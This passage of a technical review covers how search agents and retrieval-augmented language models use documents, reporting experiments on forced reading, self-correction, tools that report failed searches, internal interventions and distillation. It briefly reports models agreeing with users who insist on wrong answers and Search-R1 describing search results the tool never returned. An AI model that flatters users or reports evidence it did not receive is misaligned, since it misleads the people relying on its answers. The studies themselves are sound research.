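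On the questions where GPT-5 mini had skipped reading at minimal effort, making it read raised accuracy by 14.9 points on HotpotQA, 19.9 on 2Wiki and 14.9 on MuSiQue. The gains across all questions were smaller because the agent had already read a passage for many of them. On MuSiQue, for example, it had skipped reading on 617 of the 1,000 questions, and the improvement on those accounts for about 9.2 points of the overall 9.4-point gain.

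The next table compares the rule with a stricter prompt, which removed the exception for snippets and told the agent not to answer until it had read a passage. All figures are percentages for GPT-5 mini at minimal effort.

| Dataset | Measure | Original prompt | Strict prompt | READ-GATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Zero-read answers | 21.8 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Correct answers | 79.6 | 79.6 | 82.8 |
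| 2Wiki | Zero-read answers | 26.4 | 20.7 | 0.3 |
| 2Wiki | Correct answers | 64.4 | 61.6 | 69.7 |
| MuSiQue | Zero-read answers | 65.5 | 48.1 | 3.8 |
| MuSiQue | Correct answers | 34.2 | 37.4 | 43.6 |

The strict prompt reduced skipping on every dataset but improved accuracy only on MuSiQue. Even with that prompt, the agent answered nearly half of the MuSiQue questions without reading anything, so an operator who needs the agent to read can't rely on the prompt alone.

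READ-GATE leaves the choice of passage to the agent. On the two datasets with labelled evidence, 94% of the forced reads opened a supporting passage, so in these cases the search had found the evidence and the agent had only failed to open it. On MuSiQue, the extra reading raised the average number of steps from 2.9 to 5.0 and the amount of retrieved text from 9,711 to 14,192 tokens.

The rule requires only one read, even when a question needs several passages. Across the conditions without the rule, 43.2% of the discipline failures came from agents that had already opened at least one passage. Roh and Han tried stricter rules on 100 questions from each of two datasets, but these interrupted the agent much more often without clearly improving accuracy.

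### Inserting the passage instead

READ-GATE also gives the agent more text, which could explain the gain. To test this, Roh and Han inserted the top-ranked passage as a message from the user whenever the agent tried to answer without reading. Accuracy changed by −0.1 points on HotpotQA, −7.4 on 2Wiki and +3.9 on MuSiQue. Even the MuSiQue gain was less than half of the 9.4 points gained with READ-GATE.

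In a follow-up with 500 MuSiQue questions, inserting the passage as a user message raised accuracy by 4.4 points, slightly more than half of the 8.2-point gain from READ-GATE. Making the passage look like the result of a read action raised accuracy by 5.2 points. Roh and Han suggest that the agent benefits from choosing to read, but acknowledge that their tests don't isolate this effect.

Some of the difference has simpler explanations. On HotpotQA, the agent answered 53 questions correctly with READ-GATE but incorrectly with the inserted passage. In 21 of these, it treated the inserted passage as a remark from the user and replied to it, for example by thanking the user and offering to reconsider, instead of answering the question. The inserted passage was also always the top-ranked one, while agents that had to read chose that passage only about half the time, so some of the gain may come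 from choosing a better passage.

### Reasoning effort and thinking budgets

Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from minimal to medium reduced discipline failures from 13.3% to 4.5% of all runs on HotpotQA, from 22.1% to 5.7% on 2Wiki, and from 57.0% to 21.7% on MuSiQue. Accuracy rose to 90.8%, 88.8% and 67.1%, respectively. These gains were much larger than those from READ-GATE at minimal effort.

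In a smaller test of 100 questions per dataset, adding READ-GATE at medium effort left accuracy unchanged on HotpotQA and lowered it by 7 points on 2Wiki and 4 on MuSiQue. On 2Wiki, all eight answers that went from right to wrong came from runs that had reached the ten-step limit. READ-GATE is therefore a poor default for an agent that already reads reliably.

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. Its thinking budget sets how many tokens it can use for hidden reasoning. Raising the budget from zero to 1,024 tokens increased zero-read answers by 5.7 points on HotpotQA, 24.8 on 2Wiki and 42.6 on MuSiQue. The model also gave a net 44, 67 and 73 fewer correct answers out of 1,000, respectively.

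One question described a disease's symptoms and asked for the genus of the virus that causes it. With thinking turned off, Gemini opened a passage and correctly answered Flavivirus. With thinking turned on, it used all 1,024 tokens, searched once, opened no passages, and repeated the symptoms without naming a genus.

It is unclear why the two models differ. OpenAI's effort setting and Google's budget are different controls, and GPT-5 mini may have learned to use its tools more thoroughly at higher effort. Gemini may have reached an answer while thinking and therefore not opened a passage, but the experiment doesn't test this. Some of its lost answers on 2Wiki were incomplete because the thinking had used up part of the output limit.

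The models in these tests are small and no longer recent, so current models may skip reading less often. READ-GATE also did little for another model family, Qwen2.5. Only one of seven tests, each with 200 questions, showed a significant gain, of 6.0 points. The 3-billion-parameter model had a discipline failure rate of 78% on 2Wiki but gained only 1.5 points there. Forcing a model to read can't help much if it can't answer from what it reads.

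### Correcting an earlier answer

An agent also needs to read what it finds when a user asks it to check an earlier answer. Suppose the assistant has told the employee that she gets 12 weeks, and she asks it to look that up. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (November 2026) recreated this situation in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* by placing a model's own wrong closed-book answer in the conversation before the model searched. They used difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents.

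In runs on 100 questions, the earlier wrong answer raised the share of final answers that matched it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated the error, eight had found a page with the right answer, but only three had opened it. None of Nemotron's 21 runs had found such a page, so the same mistake had different causes in the two agents.

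When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the agents found more of the right pages but were no more likely to open one. Accuracy changed by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

In a smaller test of about 25 questions per agent, the researchers put the right page at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36–46% of runs, compared with 8–32% without this help. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 points for Nemotron, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

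Putting the decisive passage in the system message worked better. It raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with an unhelpful passage. Roh and Han gained little by inserting text, but their method was different. They waited until the agent was about to answer and inserted whichever passage ranked first, while Pagadala and colleagues started the run with excerpts chosen to settle the question.

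Nemotron had the decisive passage in its prompt, but in 19 of 51 runs it used all 20 search rounds and gave no answer. A better search engine would not have helped in those 19 runs, because the agent already had the evidence and needed to stop searching. Of the 26 answers that the scoring program could read, 21 were correct.

A separate experiment gave four models the evidence directly, without search tools, which ruled out failures to find or open it. When a model's own wrong answer appeared earlier in the conversation as a confident statement, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, while the other three lost at most 2.0. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 12.6. When they failed, Nemotron usually agreed with the user, while gpt-oss-120b declined to answer more often than it agreed. Stale reasoning traces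 have a similar effect, but in this experiment the wrong answer was visible in the conversation.

### Search tools that report a miss

A search tool normally returns its closest matches even when nothing in the collection answers the question, so the agent gets no sign that the search has failed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested whether agents would decline to answer if the tool reported that it had found nothing reliable.

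They took 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, and removed the answering passages from a Wikipedia index. The tool then reported a miss in one of several ways. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each of two models declined to answer.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Claude Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA |
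|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual passages | 15.2 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 40.7 |
| Usual passages with a warning | 20.6 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 41.3 |
| An empty list | 85.6 | 96.7 | 25.3 | 71.7 |
| An explanation that it found nothing reliable | 90.7 | 97.3 | 34.2 | 80.3 |
| The explanation, with advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 94.9 | 98.7 | 69.6 | 91.7 |

The warning had little effect while the irrelevant passages remained. Removing them made a large difference for Qwen3-8B even without an explanation, but Haiku often needed to be told that "unknown" was an acceptable answer.

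The message from the tool also worked better than an instruction in the system prompt. Averaged over these two models and Qwen3-32B, abstention rose from 24.4% to 32.3% with a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence, and to 83.7% with a tool message explaining that the search had found nothing.

When the tool returned an explanation of the miss, the larger Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, instead usually answered from memory and declined only 3.2% of the time on average. They were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%, although the automatic scoring may have counted some correct answers as wrong. The system prompt was more effective for these models, but they still declined only 17.3% of the time. Their memory was useful because the questions were about facts from Wikipedia, not a company's private rules.

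Search-R1, an open model trained to use search, almost never declined to answer. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after the search tool reported finding nothing, its reasoning described a result that the tool had not returned. Its training rewarded only answers that matched the expected one, so saying "unknown" brought no reward.

In these tests, the researchers knew which questions had no answer in the index because they had removed the passages, and the tool used that information. A real tool has to detect a miss itself. The researchers tried a detector based on search scores, set to refuse no more than 5% of answerable questions in a calibration set. With Qwen3-8B, it reported a miss on only 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 37% of those from HotpotQA. A language model that judged the passages detected 61% and 71% of these items, but it also reported a miss on 28%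 and 36% of the questions that the index could answer. An agent that follows the tool's reports could then fail to answer questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

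## Interventions inside the model

Prompts and search rules change the text a model receives. A company that runs a model on its own hardware can also change how the model computes an answer from that text, or use the model's internal values to detect when it is ignoring a document.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list in a stack of layers (32 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model). Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens and is the only way a document can affect the answer. Its many heads each draw on their own selection of earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, and researchers widely regard it as the main store of facts learned in training. Both parts add their output to the token's list of numbers. After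 the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

In the parental leave example, attention can bring "16" from the handbook chunk while feed-forward layers add support for "12". These roles overlap, because attention also carries facts learned in training to the end of the prompt from the token where a feed-forward layer added them.

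### ParamMute: switching off feed-forward layers

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for feed-forward layers that are unusually active when an answer contradicts the document. They asked Llama 3 8B each question five times without a document and kept the question if one answer came up at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then judged whether that answer conflicted with a passage containing the right one. The researchers labelled the answer unfaithful if both models found a conflict. The resulting dataset, CoFaithfulQA, draws on six existing question sets. In a sample of 900 questions, human annotators agreed with 90.4% of the labels.

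Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of units called neurons. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its value was above zero, and calculated the share of active neurons in each layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. In most layers this share was about the same for faithful and unfaithful answers, but in layers 20 to 29 it was consistently higher for the unfaithful ones.

To test whether these layers help cause unfaithful answers, the researchers multiplied the layers' activations by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Unfaithful answers became less probable as λ approached 0. The effect on faithful answers is unclear because the researchers report in one part of the appendix that these answers became more probable and in another that they became slightly less probable.

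The labelled answers also came from prompts without a document, so the comparison is between remembered answers that happen to contradict a passage and ones that agree with it. It doesn't directly compare a model ignoring a document with a model using one, and some of the difference in activity could come from the questions themselves.

The finished method sets λ to 0 in the eight layers with the largest difference, which switches off the feed-forward part of a quarter of the model's layers. Switching off ten made the model much worse at giving the document's answer. The researchers then trained a small add-on to raise the probability of the right answer from the document and to widen the gap between that answer's probability with the document and without it.

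The next table gives the average percentage of responses that contained the document's answer and the average percentage that contained the remembered answer. In CoFaithfulQA, the passages are true and the remembered answers are wrong, while ConFiQA uses altered passages. KAFT is an earlier method that trains a model on both true and altered passages.

| Method | CoFaithfulQA, document's answer | CoFaithfulQA, remembered answer | ConFiQA, document's answer | ConFiQA, remembered answer |
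|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 63.4 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| Reported opinion and instruction | 55.6 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 71.0 | 9.7 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 69.8 | 8.6 |

ParamMute raised the share of answers that followed the document by 54.6 points on ConFiQA, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved nearly all of that gain without switching off any layers. On CoFaithfulQA, a model trained with ParamMute's training step but without suppression gave the document's answer 69.5% of the time, the same as with the full method. Suppression only lowered the rate of remembered answers, from 7.0% to 6.2%. The choice of layers mattered somewhat more, as the model gave the document's answer 67.7% of the time with eight random layers switched off instead.

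The results for suppression without training are hard to reconcile. In one test, the suppressed model gave the document's answer 68.6% of the time, more often than the unmodified model. In another, which measured how similar responses were to the document's answer, it scored 0.63 against the unmodified model's 0.81. Even with the document in the prompt, the perplexity of the right answer rose from 7.4 to 46.9, which means the model gave it a lower probability. Switching off a quarter of the feed-forward layers probably removes more than facts, and the training step repairs some of the damage.

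A model modified in this way can draw on little of its own knowledge when the search fails. Without a document, the perplexity of the right answer rose from 28 to 262 after suppression, and was too high to measure after training. Such a model may suit a staff handbook assistant, where a guess is worse than no answer, but not a general chatbot.

### ReDeEP: detecting reliance on memory

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, used similar measurements to find errors in responses that had accurate documents to draw on. They calculated two scores as the model wrote each token:

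- **Context score.** For each attention head, they took the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention, then measured how similar the model's final representation of those tokens was to its representation of the token it was writing.
- **Memory score.** For each feed-forward layer, they converted the list of numbers into next-token probabilities before and after the layer, then measured how far the layer had shifted them.

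They applied both scores to responses from Llama 2 7B in which people had marked claims that the document contradicted or didn't support. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score in accurate responses than in faulty ones. In the later feed-forward layers, the memory score was higher in faulty responses. Further analysis suggested that the heads had usually attended to the right text, but that the model lost the information before it wrote the answer.

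The detector combines the scores from the heads and layers most closely linked to errors:

H = a · (memory scores) − b · (context scores)

Here a and b are positive weights fitted to labelled examples, and a higher H means that an error is more likely. The performance measure is the chance that a faulty response scores higher than an accurate one, so guessing would give 0.5. For Llama 2 7B, the better of ReDeEP's two versions reached 0.746 on the main dataset, compared with 0.729 for the best existing method. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.752 and 0.709. The detector therefore ranks about one in four such pairs wrongly. It could help an operator choose responses to check by hand, but it isn't accurate enough to block answers automatically.

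Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are approximations. A feed-forward layer can shift the next-token probabilities for reasons other than adding a remembered fact, such as grammar. As a further test, they strengthened the relevant attention heads and weakened the relevant feed-forward layers whenever H was high. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses somewhat more truthful.

### Evidence that models mostly use the document

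A third experiment seems to show the opposite. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) concluded that models make little use of memory once they have a document. They tested Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-2 on 1,209 facts, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a short context that contained the answer exactly once.

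The researchers ran the model normally, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, here "The Space Needle". They restored one internal value at a time from the normal run to see how much of the right answer's probability came back. Without a document, restoring the feed-forward output at the last token of the name recovered 0.2 on average across 50 prompts. With a document, it recovered only 0.0375. Some of this drop may come from extra noise, because the researchers added noise to the document as well as the name.

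A second test avoids that problem by leaving the prompt intact and blocking attention from the final token to one part of it. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%, while blocking attention to the answer in the document lowered it by about 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2. A related paper, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), reports similar results but more cautiously describes the reliance on memory as "potentially reduced".

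These findings are compatible with ParamMute and ReDeEP. Wadhwa and colleagues measured average behavior when a short, clear document agrees with the model's memory, whereas the other two papers examine what distinguishes the answers that go wrong. A model can rely on the document most of the time and still have unusually active feed-forward layers in the minority of cases where it doesn't. ParamMute's figures fit this account. Even on questions chosen because the model's memory contradicted the passage, the unmodified Llama 3 8B gave the document's answer 63.4% of the time and the remembered one only 10.9%.

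Sun and colleagues also found that when Llama 2 had learned the right answer, its attention heads used the document better and its feed-forward layers added less than in faulty responses. They say this agrees with the work of Wadhwa and colleagues. None of the three experiments shows what happens inside a large commercial model.

### A direction that selects the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied how a model chooses between the context and what it learned in training. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", asked for the capital, and instructed the model either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They first fine-tuned the model until it could reliably follow both instructions.

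They then copied the attention output at the final token from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying it in layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer from London to Paris or back. But the probability of "London" stayed low until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the choice of source and the later ones fetch the answer. Layer 24 appeared necessary for fetching either answer. The layers that Huang and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, 20 to 29, also come after this choice seems to happen. The two models have the same number of layers, but no experiment has tested whether the findings describe the same mechanism.

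The researchers went on to look for the choice itself in the numbers after layer 16. They compared pairs of runs that differed only in the instruction, and searched for a single direction, u, such that copying just the component along u from one run to the other would reverse the answer. Once they had it, they no longer needed the instruction. They could set the component directly:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

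Here h is the final token's vector, u is a vector of length 1, and u · h is h's component along u. The formula replaces that component with c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The model should answer from the document when c = 6 and from memory when c = −6.

A question counted as correct only if the model gave London with one setting and Paris with the other. The fine-tuned model did this 83% of the time with steering and no instruction, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same direction worked in the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 73% without training on the task. This suggests that the mechanism existed before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Steering worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context, and less well when it had to reason from the false statement.

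### Context-aware decoding

Another method leaves the layers alone and changes how the model's scores turn into text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every token, once with the document and once without. It then combines the two sets of logits:

new score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | document, question) − α · logit(y | question)

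Here y is a possible next token, and both runs include the answer written so far. With α = 0, the model behaves as usual. A larger α gives more weight to whatever the document changed.

Suppose the assistant is choosing between "12", which it remembers, and "16", which is in the handbook. The logits below are invented.

| | "12" | "16" | Probability of "16" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
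| With the document | 3.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 68% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 88% |

For α = 1, the new score for "12" is 2 × 3.0 − 4.0 = 2.0, and for "16" it is 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0. The document had raised the score of "16", but not above that of "12", and the formula magnifies that change enough to put "16" ahead. It would do the same if the handbook contained a misprint, because the calculation doesn't test whether the document is right.

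With α = 1, the method raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 9.6% to 37.7% for passages with swapped answers and from 23.8% to 34.0% for unedited passages. FLAN-T5 11B, which had further training to follow instructions, had less to gain because it already followed its documents more often. Its accuracy rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on swapped passages and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on unedited ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to FLAN-T5's earlier training on Natural Questions.

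### Decoding and steering on passages the models resisted

Dinh Ho and colleagues tested both methods on the false passages that their three models had rejected. They used the direction, system prompt and instruction that Minder and colleagues had published for each model, and also tested the prompt text without steering. The table shows the percentage of these passages for which each method made the model give the passage's answer.

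| Method | Invented, Llama | Invented, Mistral | Invented, Gemma | Web, Llama | Web, Mistral | Web, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 11.7 | 18.5 | 5.0 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| Steering prompt alone | 87.1 | 51.6 | 90.0 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 36.4 |
| Steering prompt and steering | 96.8 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 47.4 | 51.8 | 46.5 |

Much of steering's success comes from the prompt used with it. On the invented passages, steering itself added about 10 points for Llama and 8 for Gemma, but 44 for Mistral, which had responded least to the prompt. On the web passages, steering added less than a point for Llama, and the best of the ten hand-written instructions did better than steering combined with its prompt for Llama (73.7%) and Gemma (54.3%), though not for Mistral.

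Steering probably did worse on web passages partly because Dinh Ho and colleagues used directions learned from invented passages. The web passages are also less consistent, since some still contain the original answer. Mistral's result is based on only 56 web passages.

The formula suggests why decoding did so badly. Let d₀ be the remembered answer's lead over the document's answer without the document, and d its lead with the document. Context-aware decoding changes that lead to

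(1 + α)d − αd₀

The document's answer wins only if this is negative, so d must be less than α/(1 + α) times d₀. In the parental leave example, the handbook cut the lead from 3.0 to 0.5, which is easily enough. Dinh Ho and colleagues used α = 2, the value that scored best, so the passage had to cut the lead by more than a third. If a model firmly rejects a passage, the passage may not have cut the lead that far. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, since the paper doesn't report the leads.

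Raising α further isn't a simple solution, because decoding at α = 2 already garbled some answers on the longer web passages. Between a fifth and a quarter of the successful answers on those passages contained mangled text, and the researchers counted nine answers as failures because the name itself was corrupted, such as "Kobe Russell" for Kobe Bryant.

### Relevant and irrelevant documents

All of these tests reward a model for following its document, but a search often returns a page that doesn't answer the question. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models using passages that were correct, altered or irrelevant. A model scored a point for giving the passage's answer when the passage was correct or altered, and for keeping its closed-book answer, even a wrong one, when the passage was irrelevant.

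The techniques included fine-tuning, better prompts, switching off attention heads, and two methods derived from context-aware decoding, COIECD and ACD. COIECD is designed to intervene only when it detects a conflict. ACD weights the passage according to the model's uncertainty. A multi-agent technique has the model check in separate steps whether the passage is relevant and whether its answer is faithful to the passage.

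No technique did well on everything. Switching off the heads associated with memory made models follow altered passages more often, but also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant ones. ACD had the opposite effect. Averaged over all passage types, the gains on the two realistic datasets were close to zero. The table shows the best combinations on Natural Questions, meaning those where no other combination did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

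| Model and technique | Followed relevant passages (%) | Resisted irrelevant passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuning | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, ACD | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, ACD | 65.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, multi-agent | 59.1 | 73.3 |

The irrelevant passages in this test were hard to dismiss because each came from the same Wikipedia page as the right one. The other realistic dataset, DRUID, contains fact-checking claims and evidence from the web. Its scores for resisting irrelevant passages are much less reliable, since only about 17 of its 4,302 test cases (0.4%) include one.

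The third dataset, CounterFact, uses single-sentence facts. Better prompts, fine-tuning and switching off memory heads all brought models close to a perfect score on its altered facts, but brought no comparable improvement on the realistic datasets. This is a reason for caution about any method tested mainly on short false statements. Steering is one such method, and it also lost about half its success rate when Dinh Ho and colleagues moved from invented to web passages.

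Better prompts and the multi-agent technique had the most stable results across passage types, and neither requires changes inside the model. Hagström and colleagues tested one passage at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how the techniques handle several documents that disagree.

### TrustMargin: choosing between two finished answers

An operator can collect one answer from the model's memory and one from the retrieved document, then choose between them, instead of pushing the model towards one source. The ClashEval correction did this by comparing the answers' token probabilities. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two answers' probabilities, but separately checks whether the document's answer is compatible with the model's memory and whether the document supports it as an answer to the particular question.

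Let y_M be the closed-book answer and y_D the answer given with the documents. For each answer, the system calculates the average log-probability per token in three settings: with the question alone (ℓ_Q), with the question and documents (ℓ_QD), and with the documents alone (ℓ_D). A log-probability is zero for a certain answer and more negative for less likely ones. The two margins are

memory margin = ℓ_Q(y_D) − ℓ_Q(y_M)

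evidence margin = [ℓ_QD(y_D) − ℓ_D(y_D)] − [ℓ_QD(y_M) − ℓ_D(y_M)]

Subtracting ℓ_D removes the advantage that an answer gets just from appearing in the documents. A chunk about sick pay might mention "10 weeks" several times without that being relevant to parental leave. The system picks the document's answer if

memory margin + 0.5 × evidence margin > −1.5

Suppose the model learned 12 weeks in training and the handbook gives 16. Given only the question, the model assigns "12" a log-probability of −0.5 and "16" a log-probability of −2.5, so the memory margin is −2.0. If the evidence margin is 1.5, the total is −2.0 + 0.75 = −1.25, and the system correctly answers 16. If the model were more confident in 12 and "16" started at −3.0, the total would be −1.75 and the system would answer 12. The rule therefore favors answers the model learned with high confidence, whether they are correct or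 out of date.

The researchers tested three Llama models on two sets of complex questions, with 20 passages from a keyword search. The table gives average F1 on a 100-point scale. The last column shows what a system would score if it always picked the better of the two answers.

| Model | Memory only | With passages | TrustMargin | Always the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
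| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.6 | 27.7 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 50.2 |

TrustMargin requires no training and, for every model, beat both always using the document and always using memory. For the 8B model, it chose the document's answer in 76% of the cases where that answer was better, and the remembered answer in 60% of the cases where memory was better. It can't help when both answers are wrong. These questions also suit the method, because memory was often as good as retrieval. Always using the document could easily do better on questions about a company's private rules, where memory is rarely right.

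### What access each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| ParamMute | The model's weights | Finding the layers, then training |
| ReDeEP | Attention and other internal values | Fitting the detector to labelled responses |
| Steering | Internal values, which it changes as the model writes | Learning one direction for each model |
| Context-aware decoding | Scores for all possible next tokens, with and without the document | Choosing α |
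| TrustMargin | Probabilities of two given answers in three settings | Choosing the weight and threshold |

A company that reaches a model only through a provider's interface can't use ParamMute, ReDeEP or steering. Context-aware decoding is also impractical in most such cases, because the company would have to combine two full sets of scores before each token. TrustMargin needs less access, but the provider must still return probabilities for text that the company supplies, including an answer the model wouldn't have written from the same prompt. The model writes two answers and scores each three times, which adds a modest amount of computation when the answers are short.

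## Training that strengthens or weakens the use of documents

Much of ParamMute's benefit came from its training step rather than from switching off layers. A company that can train a model may therefore be able to teach it to use documents. However, training can also make a model ignore documents more often, even while its answers become more accurate.

### Learning from a larger model

Companies often use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), because the small model is cheaper to run. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that when the student later writes its own answers, it can produce partial answers that the teacher would rarely write and that the student has not been trained to continue.

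In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the answers it trains on. At each token, the teacher model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the student has read the new handbook and written "She gets". It gives "12" a probability of 0.8 and "16" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With p for the student's probabilities and r for the teacher's, the usual penalty at this token is

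Σ p · ln(p / r) = 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.36

The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so a teacher that reads the document should therefore teach the student to read it too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. They used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing.

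### The bypass rate

For the test questions, the researchers prepared several versions of each paper. The example in the table follows one of their illustrations.

| Version | Deciding sentence | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Removing the component lowers the score by 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Edited | Removing the component lowers the score by 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Paraphrased | Without the component, the score drops 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
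| Evidence deleted | None | Not enough evidence |

Unlike simple entity substitution, the edits also updated any other passage that depended on the changed fact. Reviewers then checked every test pair by hand.

The bypass rate measures how often the edit fails to change a correct answer:

bypass rate = original answers kept after the edit / questions answered correctly with the original document

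If a model answers 50 questions correctly with the original papers and gives the same answer to 15 of them after the edit, its bypass rate is 30%. Switching to a third answer lowers the bypass rate even though that answer is also wrong, so the researchers also report accuracy on the edited documents.

### Higher accuracy, more bypass

The table compares the untrained student with three kinds of training. All figures are percentages.

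| Training | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Bypass rate | Declined, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 |
| Right answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 |

Methods that improved accuracy more on the original papers also reduced it more on the edited ones. A developer who tested only with original papers would pick on-policy distillation, which had the highest bypass rate.

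Each bypass rate covers a different set of questions, because each model answered different ones correctly. Bypass also rose as a share of all questions, from about 10% (20.1% of 49.0%) to about 19% (35.8% of 52.4%), so the different sets don't explain the rise.

Accuracy on the paraphrased papers rose from 48.7% to 51.9%, so changes in wording alone do not explain the student model's lower accuracy on the edited papers. On PeerQA, a smaller set of reviewers' questions about papers, accuracy also rose on the originals, by 2.1 points, and fell on the edited versions, by 2.6 points. A 1.7-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern on both datasets.

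By a rough calculation, distillation still raises overall accuracy if fewer than about 39% of the documents resemble the edited ones, which may be true of most collections. However, an employee needs the staff handbook most for the rules that have changed.

Distillation did the most damage on questions where the student already strongly preferred one answer. Xu and colleagues measured prior strength as the untrained student's preference for the original answer without the document, and split the questions into quarters by this measure. In the weakest quarter, distillation raised the bypass rate from 12% to 17%. In the strongest, it raised the rate by 20 points, and the student kept its original answer on 49% of the questions.

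### What one document can't teach

Suppose the training data pairs the parental leave question only with the old handbook. One model learns to find the answer in the handbook, while another learns to answer "12 weeks" whenever it is given the question. Both answer correctly, so training treats them the same. Their answers differ only when the question comes with a document that gives a different length of leave.

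| Document | Supported answer | Student that reads | Student that remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old handbook | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| New handbook | 16 weeks | 16 weeks | 12 weeks |

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if each training question comes with one document, then for any model that uses documents correctly, a model that looks only at the question can do equally well on the training data.

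They also give a simple formula for it, in which u is the lead that the question alone gives "12" over "16", and v is the support a document adds to the answer it states. The lead of "12" is then u + v with the old handbook and u − v with the new one. Training on the old handbook alone rewards a large u + v, however it divides between the two. A student with u = 0 and v = 4 has the same lead, 4, as one with u = 3 and v = 1. With the new handbook, the first student's lead falls to −4, so it answers "16", while the second's is +2, so it still answers "12".

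The proof shows that the training permits a student to rely on memory, but it doesn't explain why students do. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on answers it already knew strengthened its reliance on memory. This effect would explain why bypass grew most where the prior was strongest.

The proof also doesn't explain why on-policy distillation did more harm than training on right answers, since both used one document per question. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In its experiments, students had to learn the content of documents so that they could later answer without them, and on-policy distillation was least efficient for content that the student couldn't infer. A student's own drafts probably seldom mention such content, so the teacher has little to correct. These experiments are only loosely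 comparable to the QASPER one, though, because the QASPER students were given the document.

### Two documents for each question

To close the gap, Xu and colleagues trained the student on both the original and an edited version of each document. The teacher supervised its answers to both, and the researchers added a penalty for each document:

penalty = max(0, m − s(supported answer) + s(other answer))

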